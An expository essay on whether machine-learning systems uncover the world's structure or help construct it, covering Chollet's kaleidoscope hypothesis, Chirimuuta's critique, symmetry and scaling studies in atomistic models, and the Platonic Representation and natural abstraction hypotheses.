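# Whether Learning Systems Discover the World's Patterns or Help to Make Them

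## What the dispute is about

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A program trained on photographs or English text ends up with regularities that nobody typed in. The people who build and study such programs disagree about where those regularities come from. Many researchers assume that the world has a simple underlying structure and that a good enough learner will uncover it. Critics, including philosophers of science, answer that the world is messy and that an inquirer's tools and aims help determine what counts as a pattern in it, so two good learners may arrive at different patterns.

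François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, holds a version of the first opinion. He calls it the kaleidoscope hypothesis in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. A kaleidoscope uses mirrors to turn a few glass beads into endless patterns. Chollet thinks the world similarly looks endlessly novel but can be described by recombining a relatively small number of "atoms of meaning". In his view, intelligence is the ability to extract those atoms from experience and recombine them to deal with something new.

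The philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta, who wrote *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), had watched videos of Chollet explaining this. In Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *Abstraction & Idealization* (2026), her reaction was "that's Plato". She recognised the old division between messy, always changing appearance and a reality behind it that is stable, mathematical and separable into parts. She said scientists in many fields use that division to justify mathematical descriptions, even where these depart from known facts about the system they describe.

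She prefers the more mundane explanation that scientists simplify because human beings can handle only so much complexity at once. They abstract by leaving details out, as a physics teacher leaves out friction. They also idealise by describing a system as having properties they know it lacks, as geneticists do when they assume an infinite population. If she is right, the neatness of a successful model may reflect the limits of the people who made it, and showing that nature is neat as well requires a further argument.

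Chirimuuta and Chollet did not debate each other. Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast that Tim Scarfe runs, published its interview with Chirimuuta on 23 January 2026, and the host mentioned during it that he would be speaking to Chollet the next day. Also on 23 January, the podcast released a special edition featuring both of them, and asked in its description whether the hypothesis is profound truth or "Platonic wishful thinking". The host presented the idea to Chirimuuta as the claim that the universe is basically written in code. Chollet is more careful in his textbook, where he writes of the atoms one needs in order to *describe* the universe. A critic could accept that as a remark about descriptions. The real disagreement is over Chollet's further claim about the world, that the resemblances are not only in human minds and that physical reality is full of them. He gives the likeness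 between electromagnetism and gravity as one example.

Both sides have long histories. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recommends dividing things at their natural joints and not hacking through them like a bad butcher, advice that makes sense only if the joints exist before anyone cuts. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that human beings contribute space, time and concepts such as cause to all their experience, and so know things only as they appear under those forms. Chirimuuta's emphasis on the limits of human knowers owes something to Kant.

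In the debate over machine learning, a "platonist" holds that the world has a definite structure, independent of any learner, and that good learning tends to recover it. This view does not require Plato's belief in a separate realm of forms. A constructivist holds that the patterns people find depend partly on their choices, tools and aims, so there may be no single structure for all inquirers to converge on.

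### Four readings and two curves

Suppose a thermometer in a greenhouse shows 1, 3, 5 and 7 degrees at hours 0, 1, 2 and 3. Write $x$ for the time in hours and $y$ for the temperature. The straight line

$$y = 2x + 1$$

passes through all four points. So does the wavy curve

$$y = 2x + 1 + 3\sin(\pi x),$$

because the sine term is zero at every whole number. Neither curve makes any error on the data. At an hour and a half, though, the line gives 4 degrees and the wavy curve gives 1. Put any other number in place of the 3 and the wavy curve still fits perfectly. So for any temperature one cares to name at that moment, some curve fits the four readings exactly and predicts it.

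Each curve expresses a pattern, which is a regularity that extends from the cases already seen to others and usually allows a shorter description than a list of the cases. The line needs only two numbers, a starting temperature and a rate of warming, even if it runs through a thousand readings. The wavy curve needs a couple more, for the height and period of the wave, which is still far fewer than a list of the thousand readings would need.

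The line and the wave fit the four readings equally well. A program that can draw only straight lines will return the line, as will one that penalises bends, while a program built to look for cycles might return the wave. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error. A fifth reading, at an hour and a half, would rule out at least one of the two curves, but adding a faster wave that is zero at every half-hour to a remaining curve would produce another curve that fits all five readings.

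This example resembles current AI systems more than it seems to. *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep-learning models, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, as big parametric curves fitted to large datasets. "Parametric" means that the curve's shape depends on adjustable numbers. The line has two of them and a large language model has billions, but both must give outputs for inputs that fall between the data points.

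A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained network uses internally to encode an input. In the concluding chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes the magic of deep learning as turning meaning into vectors. Suppose a program takes in logs from hundreds of greenhouses, each with four readings. If it fits lines, it can encode the log above as (1, 2), for the start and the rate. A program that fits waves of a fixed period might encode the same log as (1, 2, 3), with the height of the wave as the extra entry.

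A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes but that someone posits to explain what they do observe. The thermometer shows temperatures but not the rate of warming, so the rate is latent. Anyone who thinks the wavy curve describes the real temperatures will posit something further, perhaps a fan that cools the air every other hour. That fan, if there is one, is in the greenhouse, while the vector (1, 2, 3) is in the program. Much of the dispute is about when one may infer what is in the greenhouse from the numbers inside a program that predicts well.

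It is hard to deny the platonist's point that a greenhouse either has a fan or does not. Chirimuuta's objection concerns how scientists decide what counts as noise. Suppose the temperature really does wobble. A grower who wants the average for the night will smooth the wobble away as noise, while a botanist who studies how seedlings react to sudden cold will keep it as the signal. In the interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Chirimuuta pressed this point even against a moderate view, which borrows the phrase "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and holds only that the world has regularities that noise sometimes hides. She said that scientists decide which irregularities in a dataset are irrelevant, and that what one scientist discards may matter to another, or to how the system works outside the laboratory. She added that scientists are probably also creating pattern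 when they remove the noise.

Scientists choose what to discard, but the greenhouse example does not establish the much stronger claim that their choices create patterns. The grower and the botanist could both be right about the same air, and a platonist can then reply that the air contains two patterns and that each of them found one.

### Four claims that people run together

Under the heading of platonism, four claims tend to travel as a group:

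1. *Structure.* The world has structure that does not depend on any learner.
2. *Agreement.* Capable learners come to agree. Researchers call this convergence: different learners become more alike as they improve.
3. *Truth.* What they agree on is the structure of the world.
4. *Bias.* A learner needs the right inductive bias to reach that structure.

The truth claim presupposes both structure and agreement, but the claims can otherwise be combined fairly freely. One can accept structure, for example, and still doubt that learners will agree. A greenhouse with a fan works in a definite way, but a program that fits lines and a program that looks for cycles can keep disagreeing about it as long as nobody takes a reading between the hourly ones.

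A thousand programs restricted to straight lines, given the same four readings, would all agree that the temperature at an hour and a half is 4 degrees. If the wavy curve is the true one, they are all wrong, and they agree only because they share a bias. People have been in a similar position. Chirimuuta's example is reflex theory, which dominated thinking about the brain for a few decades around 1900. In its most ambitious form, it treated every function of the brain as a version of a loop from sensation to movement. Decades of agreement among experts did not make the theory correct, and even the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who was heavily committed to it, admitted that the simple reflex was an idealisation and probably did not exist.

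One version of the bias claim is trivial. Every learner that predicts has some bias, because a learner with no preference among the curves could not predict anything at an hour and a half. People disagree about whether someone has to supply a bias that suits the world, or whether a big enough model with enough data will succeed with whatever bias it happens to have. Chollet reports that "scale is all you need" was the prevailing story in his field, especially in early 2023, and he rejects it. He holds that intelligence draws on innate prior knowledge, among other things, and he designed ARC-AGI on the assumption that everyone who takes it starts from the knowledge systems humans are born with. (Much of his complaint against scaling is instead that a classic deep-learning model cannot recombine what it has learned once training is over.) Researchers in geometric deep learning make a related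 bet when they build geometrical assumptions into a network before it sees any data.

A constructivist can also accept that a learner needs a bias, and may even welcome it. A platonist thinks a bias is right when it matches the world, whereas a constructivist first asks what the learner is for, and counts the bias as part of what the learner contributes to the pattern. Both accept that four points do not determine a curve, so this fact does not favour either view.

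With some rounding off, the main positions accept the following:

| Position | Structure | Agreement | Truth | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platonist, relying on the right bias | Yes, and it is simple | Among learners with the right bias | Yes | Yes |
| Platonist, relying on scale | Yes | Yes, as learners improve | Yes | No, data and capacity are enough |
| Patterns are real but many | Yes, of many kinds | Among learners with similar aims | Yes, about one pattern among several | A bias selects which pattern a learner finds |
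| Constructivist | Nature constrains inquiry but has no single structure | Not in general | No | Some bias is always at work, and none is right for every purpose |

Chollet belongs in the first row. If the atoms are few and turn up everywhere, as he hypothesizes, learners that are good at extracting them should extract much the same ones. This agreement is still an inference, and it could fail. In the greenhouse example, two programs might both compress their logs well and still divide them into different parts.

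The position in the constructivist row is the easiest to caricature. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Chirimuuta said that how things happen to be, as experiments reveal it, limits what a theory can claim, so a theory is not a free work of imagination like a poem. She separated her position from the branches of sociology that treat theories as social constructs which nature does not constrain. But she doubts that there is one way nature is, to which every successful theory must conform. Nature may be inexhaustibly complex. If so, any one representation would leave something out, other representations would always be possible, and there would be no reason to expect inquiry as a whole to converge.

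She said she was "not so convinced" by the idea of one final theory. Machine Learning Street Talk gave that part of the conversation a stronger heading, "The Myth of Converging Truth". She acknowledged that her view comes from thinking about the biological sciences, where particular cases accumulate and are hard to fit under a common theory, and that a physicist would find it much more natural to expect a single set of fundamental laws that could explain everything.

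## The view that the world is simple underneath and the right biases expose it

The physicist's hope for a few fundamental laws has a counterpart in machine learning. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017), Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick used the simplicity of physics to explain why neural networks succeed. They pointed out that a greyscale photograph with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, can be any of $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ images, vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe. A program that had to learn a separate answer for each image would never finish. Yet networks with a few million weights (adjustable numbers) classify photographs well.

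They answer that physics produces only a tiny and peculiar subset of all possible functions. The formula for a system's energy usually multiplies together no more than four quantities at a time. Things mostly affect their neighbours, and the same law holds everywhere. For example, suppose the energy of a 28 by 28 pixel image depends on pairs of pixels. A general formula needs 306,936 coefficients, one for each pair. If only adjacent pixels interact, it needs 1,512. If the law is also the same everywhere, it needs two, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical.

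Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick added that things in nature often form in stages, which suits networks with many layers. They proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs $2^n$ neurons to multiply $n$ numbers together to any desired accuracy, while a deep network needs about $4n$. For twenty numbers, that is over a million neurons compared with about eighty.

Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis similarly holds that every domain is built from a few atoms of meaning. This is a broader claim than the one about physics. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick could point to known equations, and the physical process that produces a photograph of a cat obeys them. Nobody has comparable equations for contract law or gossip, so applying the hypothesis to them means assuming that they are similarly simple.

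### Nine weights instead of 614,656

Michael Bronstein, Joan Bruna, Taco Cohen and Petar Veličković showed how to build one part of this simplicity into a network in *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021). Their starting point is the symmetries of a domain, meaning the transformations that leave its essential structure alone, such as shifting a picture or rotating a molecule. A network $f$ is equivariant to a group of transformations if

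$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in the group and every input $x$. Suppose $f$ marks the edges in a picture and $g$ shifts the picture three pixels to the right. Equivariance means that shifting the picture and then marking the edges gives the same result as marking the edges and then shifting. The transformation may act differently on outputs than on inputs. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms but leaves its energy unchanged, and researchers call that special case invariance.

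A fully connected layer that turns one 28 by 28 image into another has a separate weight for each pair of input and output pixels. With 784 pixels in each image, that is $784^2 = 614{,}656$ weights. A 3 by 3 convolution computes each output pixel from the corresponding input pixel and its eight neighbours, using the same nine weights everywhere in the image.

Symmetry accounts for only part of this reduction. If the layer must treat all positions alike (and, for simplicity, the image wraps around at its edges), the weights for one output pixel determine the weights for all the others, and the number of weights falls from 614,656 to 784. The further assumption that only neighbours matter reduces it to 9.

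A learner with fewer weights to find needs fewer examples. Suppose someone picks nine secret weights for a convolution and shows a learner pairs of images, before and after the convolution. Each pair supplies 784 equations, one for every output pixel. A learner that knows it is looking for nine numbers can find them from one reasonably varied image. A fully connected learner has 614,656 unknowns and needs 784 independent images to find them. Chollet makes the same point about real photographs in his textbook, explaining that convolutional networks need fewer training samples because the visual world is translation-invariant.

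Now suppose the secret operation brightens the left half of the image and leaves the right half alone. No choice of nine weights can do that, so the convolution will still make errors after a million examples, while the fully connected learner has the operation exactly right after 784. A bias that matches the data therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but one that doesn't match causes errors that more data can't remove. A theorem about learning shows that some bias is unavoidable, so holders of this view advise choosing one that is true of the domain.

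Even a true bias can do harm if engineers have to take shortcuts to keep the computation manageable. Equivariant models of atoms need much more computation when the quantity to predict varies finely with direction, so their builders often drop the fine angular detail and reconstruct it from products of coarser features. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested this shortcut on gold crystals whose atoms they had slightly displaced. They fitted each model to one structure of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. Models that represented the detail directly did well on the new structures, while those that had to reconstruct it could fit the first structure but often predicted the others no better than a model that always predicts zero. The shortcut was at fault, since even a small equivariant model without it did well.

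### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that researchers should stop building their knowledge into AI systems, even when that knowledge is correct. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". Massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off and someone eventually does better with more search and learning. He attributes this to the exponential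 fall in the cost of computation, which researchers tend to ignore because a typical project is too short for it to matter.

Sutton places space, objects and symmetries in the "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex, outside world", and he wants programs that can discover such things for themselves. He accepts that there is something out there to find, so he is not a constructivist, but he denies that it is simple or that people should write it into the programs.

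But his own survey includes a piece of built-in knowledge that survived, the nine weights. Modern vision networks, he wrote, use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Rieck notes in *The Better Lesson?* that Yann LeCun described convolutional networks in 1989, but they overtook the established vision methods only in 2012, after graphics processors had made them practical to train. They did not scale by the standards of the 1980s, so a reviewer who applied Sutton's lesson then would have rejected one of the field's great successes. Rieck thinks that the choice between scale and domain knowledge is often a false one.

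Sutton's examples also leave open whether symmetries should be built in. Most of them are about researchers who built in the way they believed people think about chess or speech. The energy of a molecule does not depend on which way the molecule faces, whatever anyone believes about it, so building in rotational symmetry could be worthwhile even if building in human chess heuristics is not. Sutton does list symmetries among the things to leave out, but he gives no example where building one in proved worse, so experiments have to settle the question.

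### Colliding objects and folded proteins

A network with no built-in symmetry can still learn one from examples. The usual method is data augmentation, in which researchers add rotated copies of each training example, with the answers rotated to match. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer, the general-purpose design behind large language models, with an equivariant transformer chosen for its similar structure. Both received the positions of three to ten rigid objects at two moments in a simulation of the objects falling and colliding, and had to predict their positions at a third.

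As expected, the equivariant network was clearly better when data were scarce. Augmentation closed that gap, provided the ordinary transformer went through the data thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, however, the equivariant network still had about half the ordinary transformer's error at every computing budget across a thousandfold range. This result is harder to reconcile with the Bitter Lesson, because the advantage should have vanished there if a built-in symmetry were only a substitute for missing data.

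The result has limits. Brehmer and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but real training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten, partly because current hardware and software suit ordinary transformers better. The largest amount of computation they tested was also about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. The ordinary transformer's error fell slightly faster as computation grew, but the difference was within the uncertainty of the fit.

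AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, is the most famous case supporting Sutton's view. Its predecessor had rotational symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. DeepMind removed that constraint and trained the new network on randomly rotated copies of the molecular structures instead. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but not that dropping it caused the success, because DeepMind redesigned much of the rest of the system at the same time.

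### Forces between atoms

The most thorough tests come from chemistry. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a program that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one from their elements and positions. Researchers train it on the results of quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it.

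Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, have the best evidence for building the symmetry in. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and found that the error fell as a power of the computation $C$:

$$\text{error} \propto C^{-\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was 0.14 for a network without rotational symmetry, 0.17 and 0.26 for two simpler symmetric designs, and 0.40 for the network with the most detailed equivariant features. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the error by about 28 per cent in the network without symmetry and about 60 per cent in the most detailed one. On these numbers, the symmetric network's advantage grows with the computing budget, the reverse of Sutton's prediction. Augmentation did not change the exponent.

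Within months, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) reported rival results in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They scaled up PET, a transformer-based network with no built-in rotational symmetry, to 730 million parameters. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, it scored 0.924 on the main accuracy measure, against 0.925 for eSEN, the equivariant design with the exponent of 0.40. On a collection of drug-like molecules, peptides and water, a smaller PET had a lower energy error than eSEN on all seven subsets and a lower force error on five. The smaller PET went through the data three times as often, although Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was about the same.

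One reason for the conflict may be the choice of comparison network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not get ordinary transformers to train stably on the task, so for their network without symmetry they used a basic one that passes messages between neighbouring atoms. It got worse when they added layers. Its low exponent may therefore reflect a weak design as well as the missing symmetry. They also list the modest scale of their experiments as a limitation.

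Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, varied the amount of help within one design. None of their networks had rotational symmetry built in, but some received ready-made encodings of the angles and distances between atoms. The errors in the forces, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, were as follows:

| Parameters | Training structures | With encodings | Without encodings |
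|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 9.35 | 10.21 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 6.61 | 7.22 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 6.88 | 7.55 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 5.10 | 5.23 |

The encodings cut the error by 8 or 9 per cent in the first three rows and by about 2 per cent in the last. For energies, the large network with the large dataset did slightly better without them. This looks like an instance of the Bitter Lesson, but it appeared only with both more data and a bigger network.

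Even these researchers built a good deal of physics into their networks. Qu and colleagues enforced the conservation of energy and the rule that relabelling identical atoms changes nothing. Bigi and colleagues explain why some symmetries have to be built in by roughly counting the transformed copies that a network would otherwise need. Rotations take about 20,000 copies if each step shifts an atom at a distance of 4 ångströms by a tenth of an ångström. That is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in different orientations. But thirty neighbouring atoms can be listed in $30!$ orders, more than $10^{32}$, and no dataset could cover them. In this literature, "unconstrained" usually means only that rotational symmetry is not built in.

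### What a learned symmetry is evidence for

If equivariant networks outperformed unconstrained ones at every scale, that would suggest that the bias matches something in the world and that people have to supply it. If unconstrained networks caught up and had become nearly equivariant, the symmetry would still look real, but the hand-built bias would be unnecessary. The worst result for the platonist would be an unconstrained network that outperformed the equivariant ones while ignoring the symmetry, since that would suggest that the symmetry was an artefact of how physicists prefer to write things down.

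For atoms, researchers' findings are closest to the second possibility. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much PET's predictions vary when the input is rotated. The typical variation was 10 per cent of the network's ordinary error for energies and 31 per cent for forces. For about the first twenty passes through the training data, the outputs behaved mostly like quantities without a direction, and then the predicted forces quite suddenly began to turn with the molecule.

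The learned symmetry is only approximate, however. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) grades published models by how exactly they respect rotational symmetry. Models with the symmetry built in score at or near 1, while PET and similar models score near 0. These scores are consistent with the smaller figures above, because a network can fail a test of numerical exactness and still have a symmetry error well below its other errors. More surprisingly, some models without built-in mirror symmetry learned it almost perfectly while others failed, and the size of the training set alone did not predict which, so scale can produce a symmetry but does not guarantee it.

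Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a component of the electron density in organic molecules that varies very finely with direction. After 2,000 passes through the data, it had learned nothing and predicted only zeros. It learned the target when they gave it a richer description of the directions between atoms at the input, without imposing any symmetry on the rest of the network. A believer in the right bias would hope for this sort of case, because a small hint about the geometry succeeded where more training had not.

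Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, went further and gave a plain transformer only the atoms' coordinates and elements, plus some global facts such as total charge. In its early layers, the influence of one atom on another fell roughly as the inverse square of the distance, which resembles electrostatic force. It dropped away at around 6 to 12 ångströms, close to the cut-offs that chemists choose by hand. As a check, they trained networks on invented energy laws, $1/r^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ equal to 1, 2 or 4. The exponents they recovered were far from the true values with little data and small networks, but approached them as both grew.

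These results would be hard to explain if the regularities existed only in the minds of chemists. Still, a constructivist can reply that augmentation teaches a symmetry the researcher already knows, so adding rotated copies to the training set only moves the bias from the network into the data. The answers in the training sets also come from calculations and simulators that physicists wrote, using equations that already respect the symmetry. Strictly speaking, then, the networks recovered structure in a human model of atoms. A platonist can answer that the model is a good one. For example, simulations with the network of Qu and colleagues reproduced the densities and heats of vaporisation that chemists measure in real liquids.

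The colliding objects raise a subtler difficulty. Gravity pulls objects in a room down and not sideways, so their behaviour is not symmetric under rotation. To make the task symmetric, Brehmer and colleagues had to treat the direction of gravity as an input and rotate it with everything else. Whether the data have the symmetry therefore depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system, the kind of choice Chirimuuta emphasises. But once the investigator has chosen a boundary that includes gravity, the symmetry holds regardless of what the investigator prefers.

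I think the evidence from physics strongly supports the view that the world has structure, but it is mixed on whether that structure must be built into learning systems. I would not extend either conclusion far beyond physics. Researchers know the symmetries of space exactly, and even Chirimuuta grants that physicists have reason to expect unity. The kaleidoscope hypothesis also covers biology, language and social life, and experiments on rotating molecules provide little evidence about whether those are also made from a small set of basic elements.

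### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's own benchmarks might seem a better test, since they require the skill that he calls intelligence. An original ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. AI systems now do very well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, verified a score of 97.5 per cent on the first version (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The third version replaces the grids with interactive environments, and no leading model scored even 1 per cent at its release in March 2026. In September the Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

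These scores are evidence against the claim that such puzzles are out of reach for current methods. They do not show that the world is built from a few basic elements, because people designed the puzzles around a small stock of ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry. A system could solve every puzzle even if nothing outside the benchmark were built that way.

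## The view that capable learners converge on one picture of the world

Two systems can earn the same score on a benchmark while representing its problems in entirely different ways. Some researchers nevertheless expect capable systems to develop similar internal representations, without anyone building the right symmetries into them. If they are right, programs left to discover everything on their own, as Sutton advises, would end up with the same picture of the world, though Sutton did not draw this conclusion himself.

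*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. It treats a photograph of a scene and a sentence about it as two projections of one reality, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text should therefore approach the same representation as both improve. That representation would be a statistical model of the world that produced both kinds of data.

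Other researchers had already discussed the possibility that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. They called it the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation reflects reality. They compare their idea with convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on the truth. So they need to argue both that networks come to share a representation and that this representation is accurate.

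### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes three pressures towards agreement, one of which is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell photographs taken by day from photographs taken at night can measure the overall brightness, or look for a blue sky or lit street lamps. If it must also recognise faces and judge distances, these shortcuts are no longer enough. Each added task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a great many tasks at once.

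The number of possible pictures may shrink without falling to one, though, and the pressure to converge applies only to general-purpose systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and a system that keeps a car in its lane might have little in common. They add that a shortcut detached from reality may even work better for a narrow purpose.

The argument from capacity rests on the assumption that there is a best representation for the usual training objectives. A small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks of different designs will then learn different approximations. Large networks can both express it, so they converge. This explains why size would promote convergence if a single best representation exists, but it gives no reason to think that one does, which is much of what a constructivist doubts.

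Greater capacity can also make agreement less likely, because a bigger network can fit the same data in more ways. A large enough program could draw the line through the greenhouse readings or any of the wavy curves. Huh and colleagues rely on the tendency of deep networks to find simple fits even when nobody penalises complicated ones, and they hypothesise that this tendency grows stronger with size. It is an inductive bias, so this kind of platonist needs a bias after all. Unlike the biases in geometric deep learning, it comes with the networks and their training, so nobody has to choose it to suit the domain. However, what is simple for a network may not be simple in nature. To connect the two, Huh and colleagues appeal to many scientists' belief that the fundamental laws are simple.

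### A dog, a postman and two sensors

Huh and colleagues describe these pressures informally, but they also offer a proof for a world much simpler than ours. That world is a sequence of separate events drawn from an unknown probability distribution. A sensor turns events into observations one-to-one, without noise or loss of information. The same event always produces the same observation, and different events always produce different ones.

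In one thought experiment, exactly one event from a long list happens in a front garden at each moment, such as a dog coming to the gate or a postman arriving. A camera produces a different picture for each event, and a microphone produces a different sound, such as a bark for the dog or a doorbell for the postman.

One learner receives the pictures and another the sounds. Both are contrastive learners, which means that they learn by telling two kinds of pairs apart. In a positive pair, the two observations come from nearby moments. In a negative pair, they come from moments picked independently at random. The learner assigns a vector to each observation and scores a pair by the dot product of its two vectors (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Training pushes this score towards the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. Apart from a constant, that equals the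 pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two observations:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ as a positive pair, and the denominator is the probability of drawing them as a negative pair.

Suppose the dog and the postman each have probability 0.1 and together make up 0.04 of the positive pairs. If they were independent, they would make up $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The ratio is 4, so the PMI is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Independent events have a PMI of zero, and events paired less often than expected by chance have a negative PMI.

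The microphone gives the same figure. A bark occurs exactly when the dog comes and the doorbell rings exactly when the postman does, so the probabilities are again 0.1, 0.1 and 0.04. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of events. With enough data and successful training, the two learners end up with the same table of similarities, except that the entries in one may all differ from those in the other by the same constant. This happens even though one learner has received only pictures and the other only sounds. Their vectors can still differ, because rotating all of a learner's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Huh and colleagues also assume that the world is smooth enough for vectors with the required dot products to exist.

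So in this world the learners agree, and what they agree on is true of the events, though fairly limited. The table records which events occur together, and it is symmetric, so it cannot show whether the dog comes because of the postman or the postman because of the dog. Huh and colleagues even allow that an "event" may be only an index that ties observations together, with no further physical meaning. The proof also starts from a world already divided into separate events, so a constructivist who thinks that inquirers do the dividing could accept every step of it.

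### When a sensor loses information

The two tables match only because both sensors are one-to-one. Suppose a neighbour also has probability 0.1, rings the same doorbell as the postman, and never appears near the dog. The camera distinguishes the two visitors, so its PMI for the dog and the postman is still 1.39. The microphone can't tell them apart, so the probability of the doorbell rises to 0.2, while its joint probability with a bark stays at 0.04. The ratio falls to $0.04/(0.2 \times 0.1) = 2$, and the PMI to about 0.69. Both learners are right about their own data, so a longer recording would not make their values agree.

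Huh and colleagues concede that their mathematical argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observation, and that models with access to fundamentally different information cannot arrive at the same representation. They doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that any picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a more cautious hypothesis, that the information shared by the two inputs and the capacity of each model limit how alike the models can become. Consistent with this, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, although similarity in the main comparison reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

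The idealised argument works quite well on real data about colour. Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often colours appear together in small photographs, and others from language models trained on text. The maps roughly agree with each other and with the layout of colours in human perception. Colour is a favourable case because photographs show it directly and people often write about it. A learner with only a sense of touch could work out the shapes of things but not their colours.

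"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also names causes of agreement that have little to do with reality. Researchers often want systems that reason as people do, and they give more attention to designs that suit the available hardware. Either could make networks more alike even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Concepts that survive translation

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis concerns individual concepts, such as tree or temperature, rather than whole tables of similarities. According to the hypothesis, short summaries of the world can leave out nearly all the detail and still support good predictions, and a wide variety of minds will settle on the same summaries. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and wants to know whether people will be able to understand a machine's concepts.

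Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain the idea with one of Wentworth's examples, a spinning gear. One can work out how fast the whole gear is turning from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch and the patch's distance from the axle. The jiggling of a single atom can't be worked out from distant parts of the gear, because noise soon obscures its effects. Anyone who deals with the gear from a distance may need to know its speed, but hardly anyone could use information about one atom's jiggling.

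The useful summaries must also be distinct. A gear's speed and its temperature should both count as natural, but the endless blends made by multiplying powers of the two should not, since otherwise each mind might choose a different blend. A mind does not have to use every natural summary. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but should learn the concept from a few examples.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of this view into a theorem. They start from a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of their surroundings. Their models assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each model explains the connection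 between the parts with its own latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

Write $\Lambda$ for Alice's latent. Mediation is the condition that the two parts are independent once one knows $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

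In other words, everything that the parts have to do with each other goes through the latent. Redundancy is the condition that either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell require Alice's and Bob's latents to satisfy mediation, because each is supposed to explain the connection fully. They prove that Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy.

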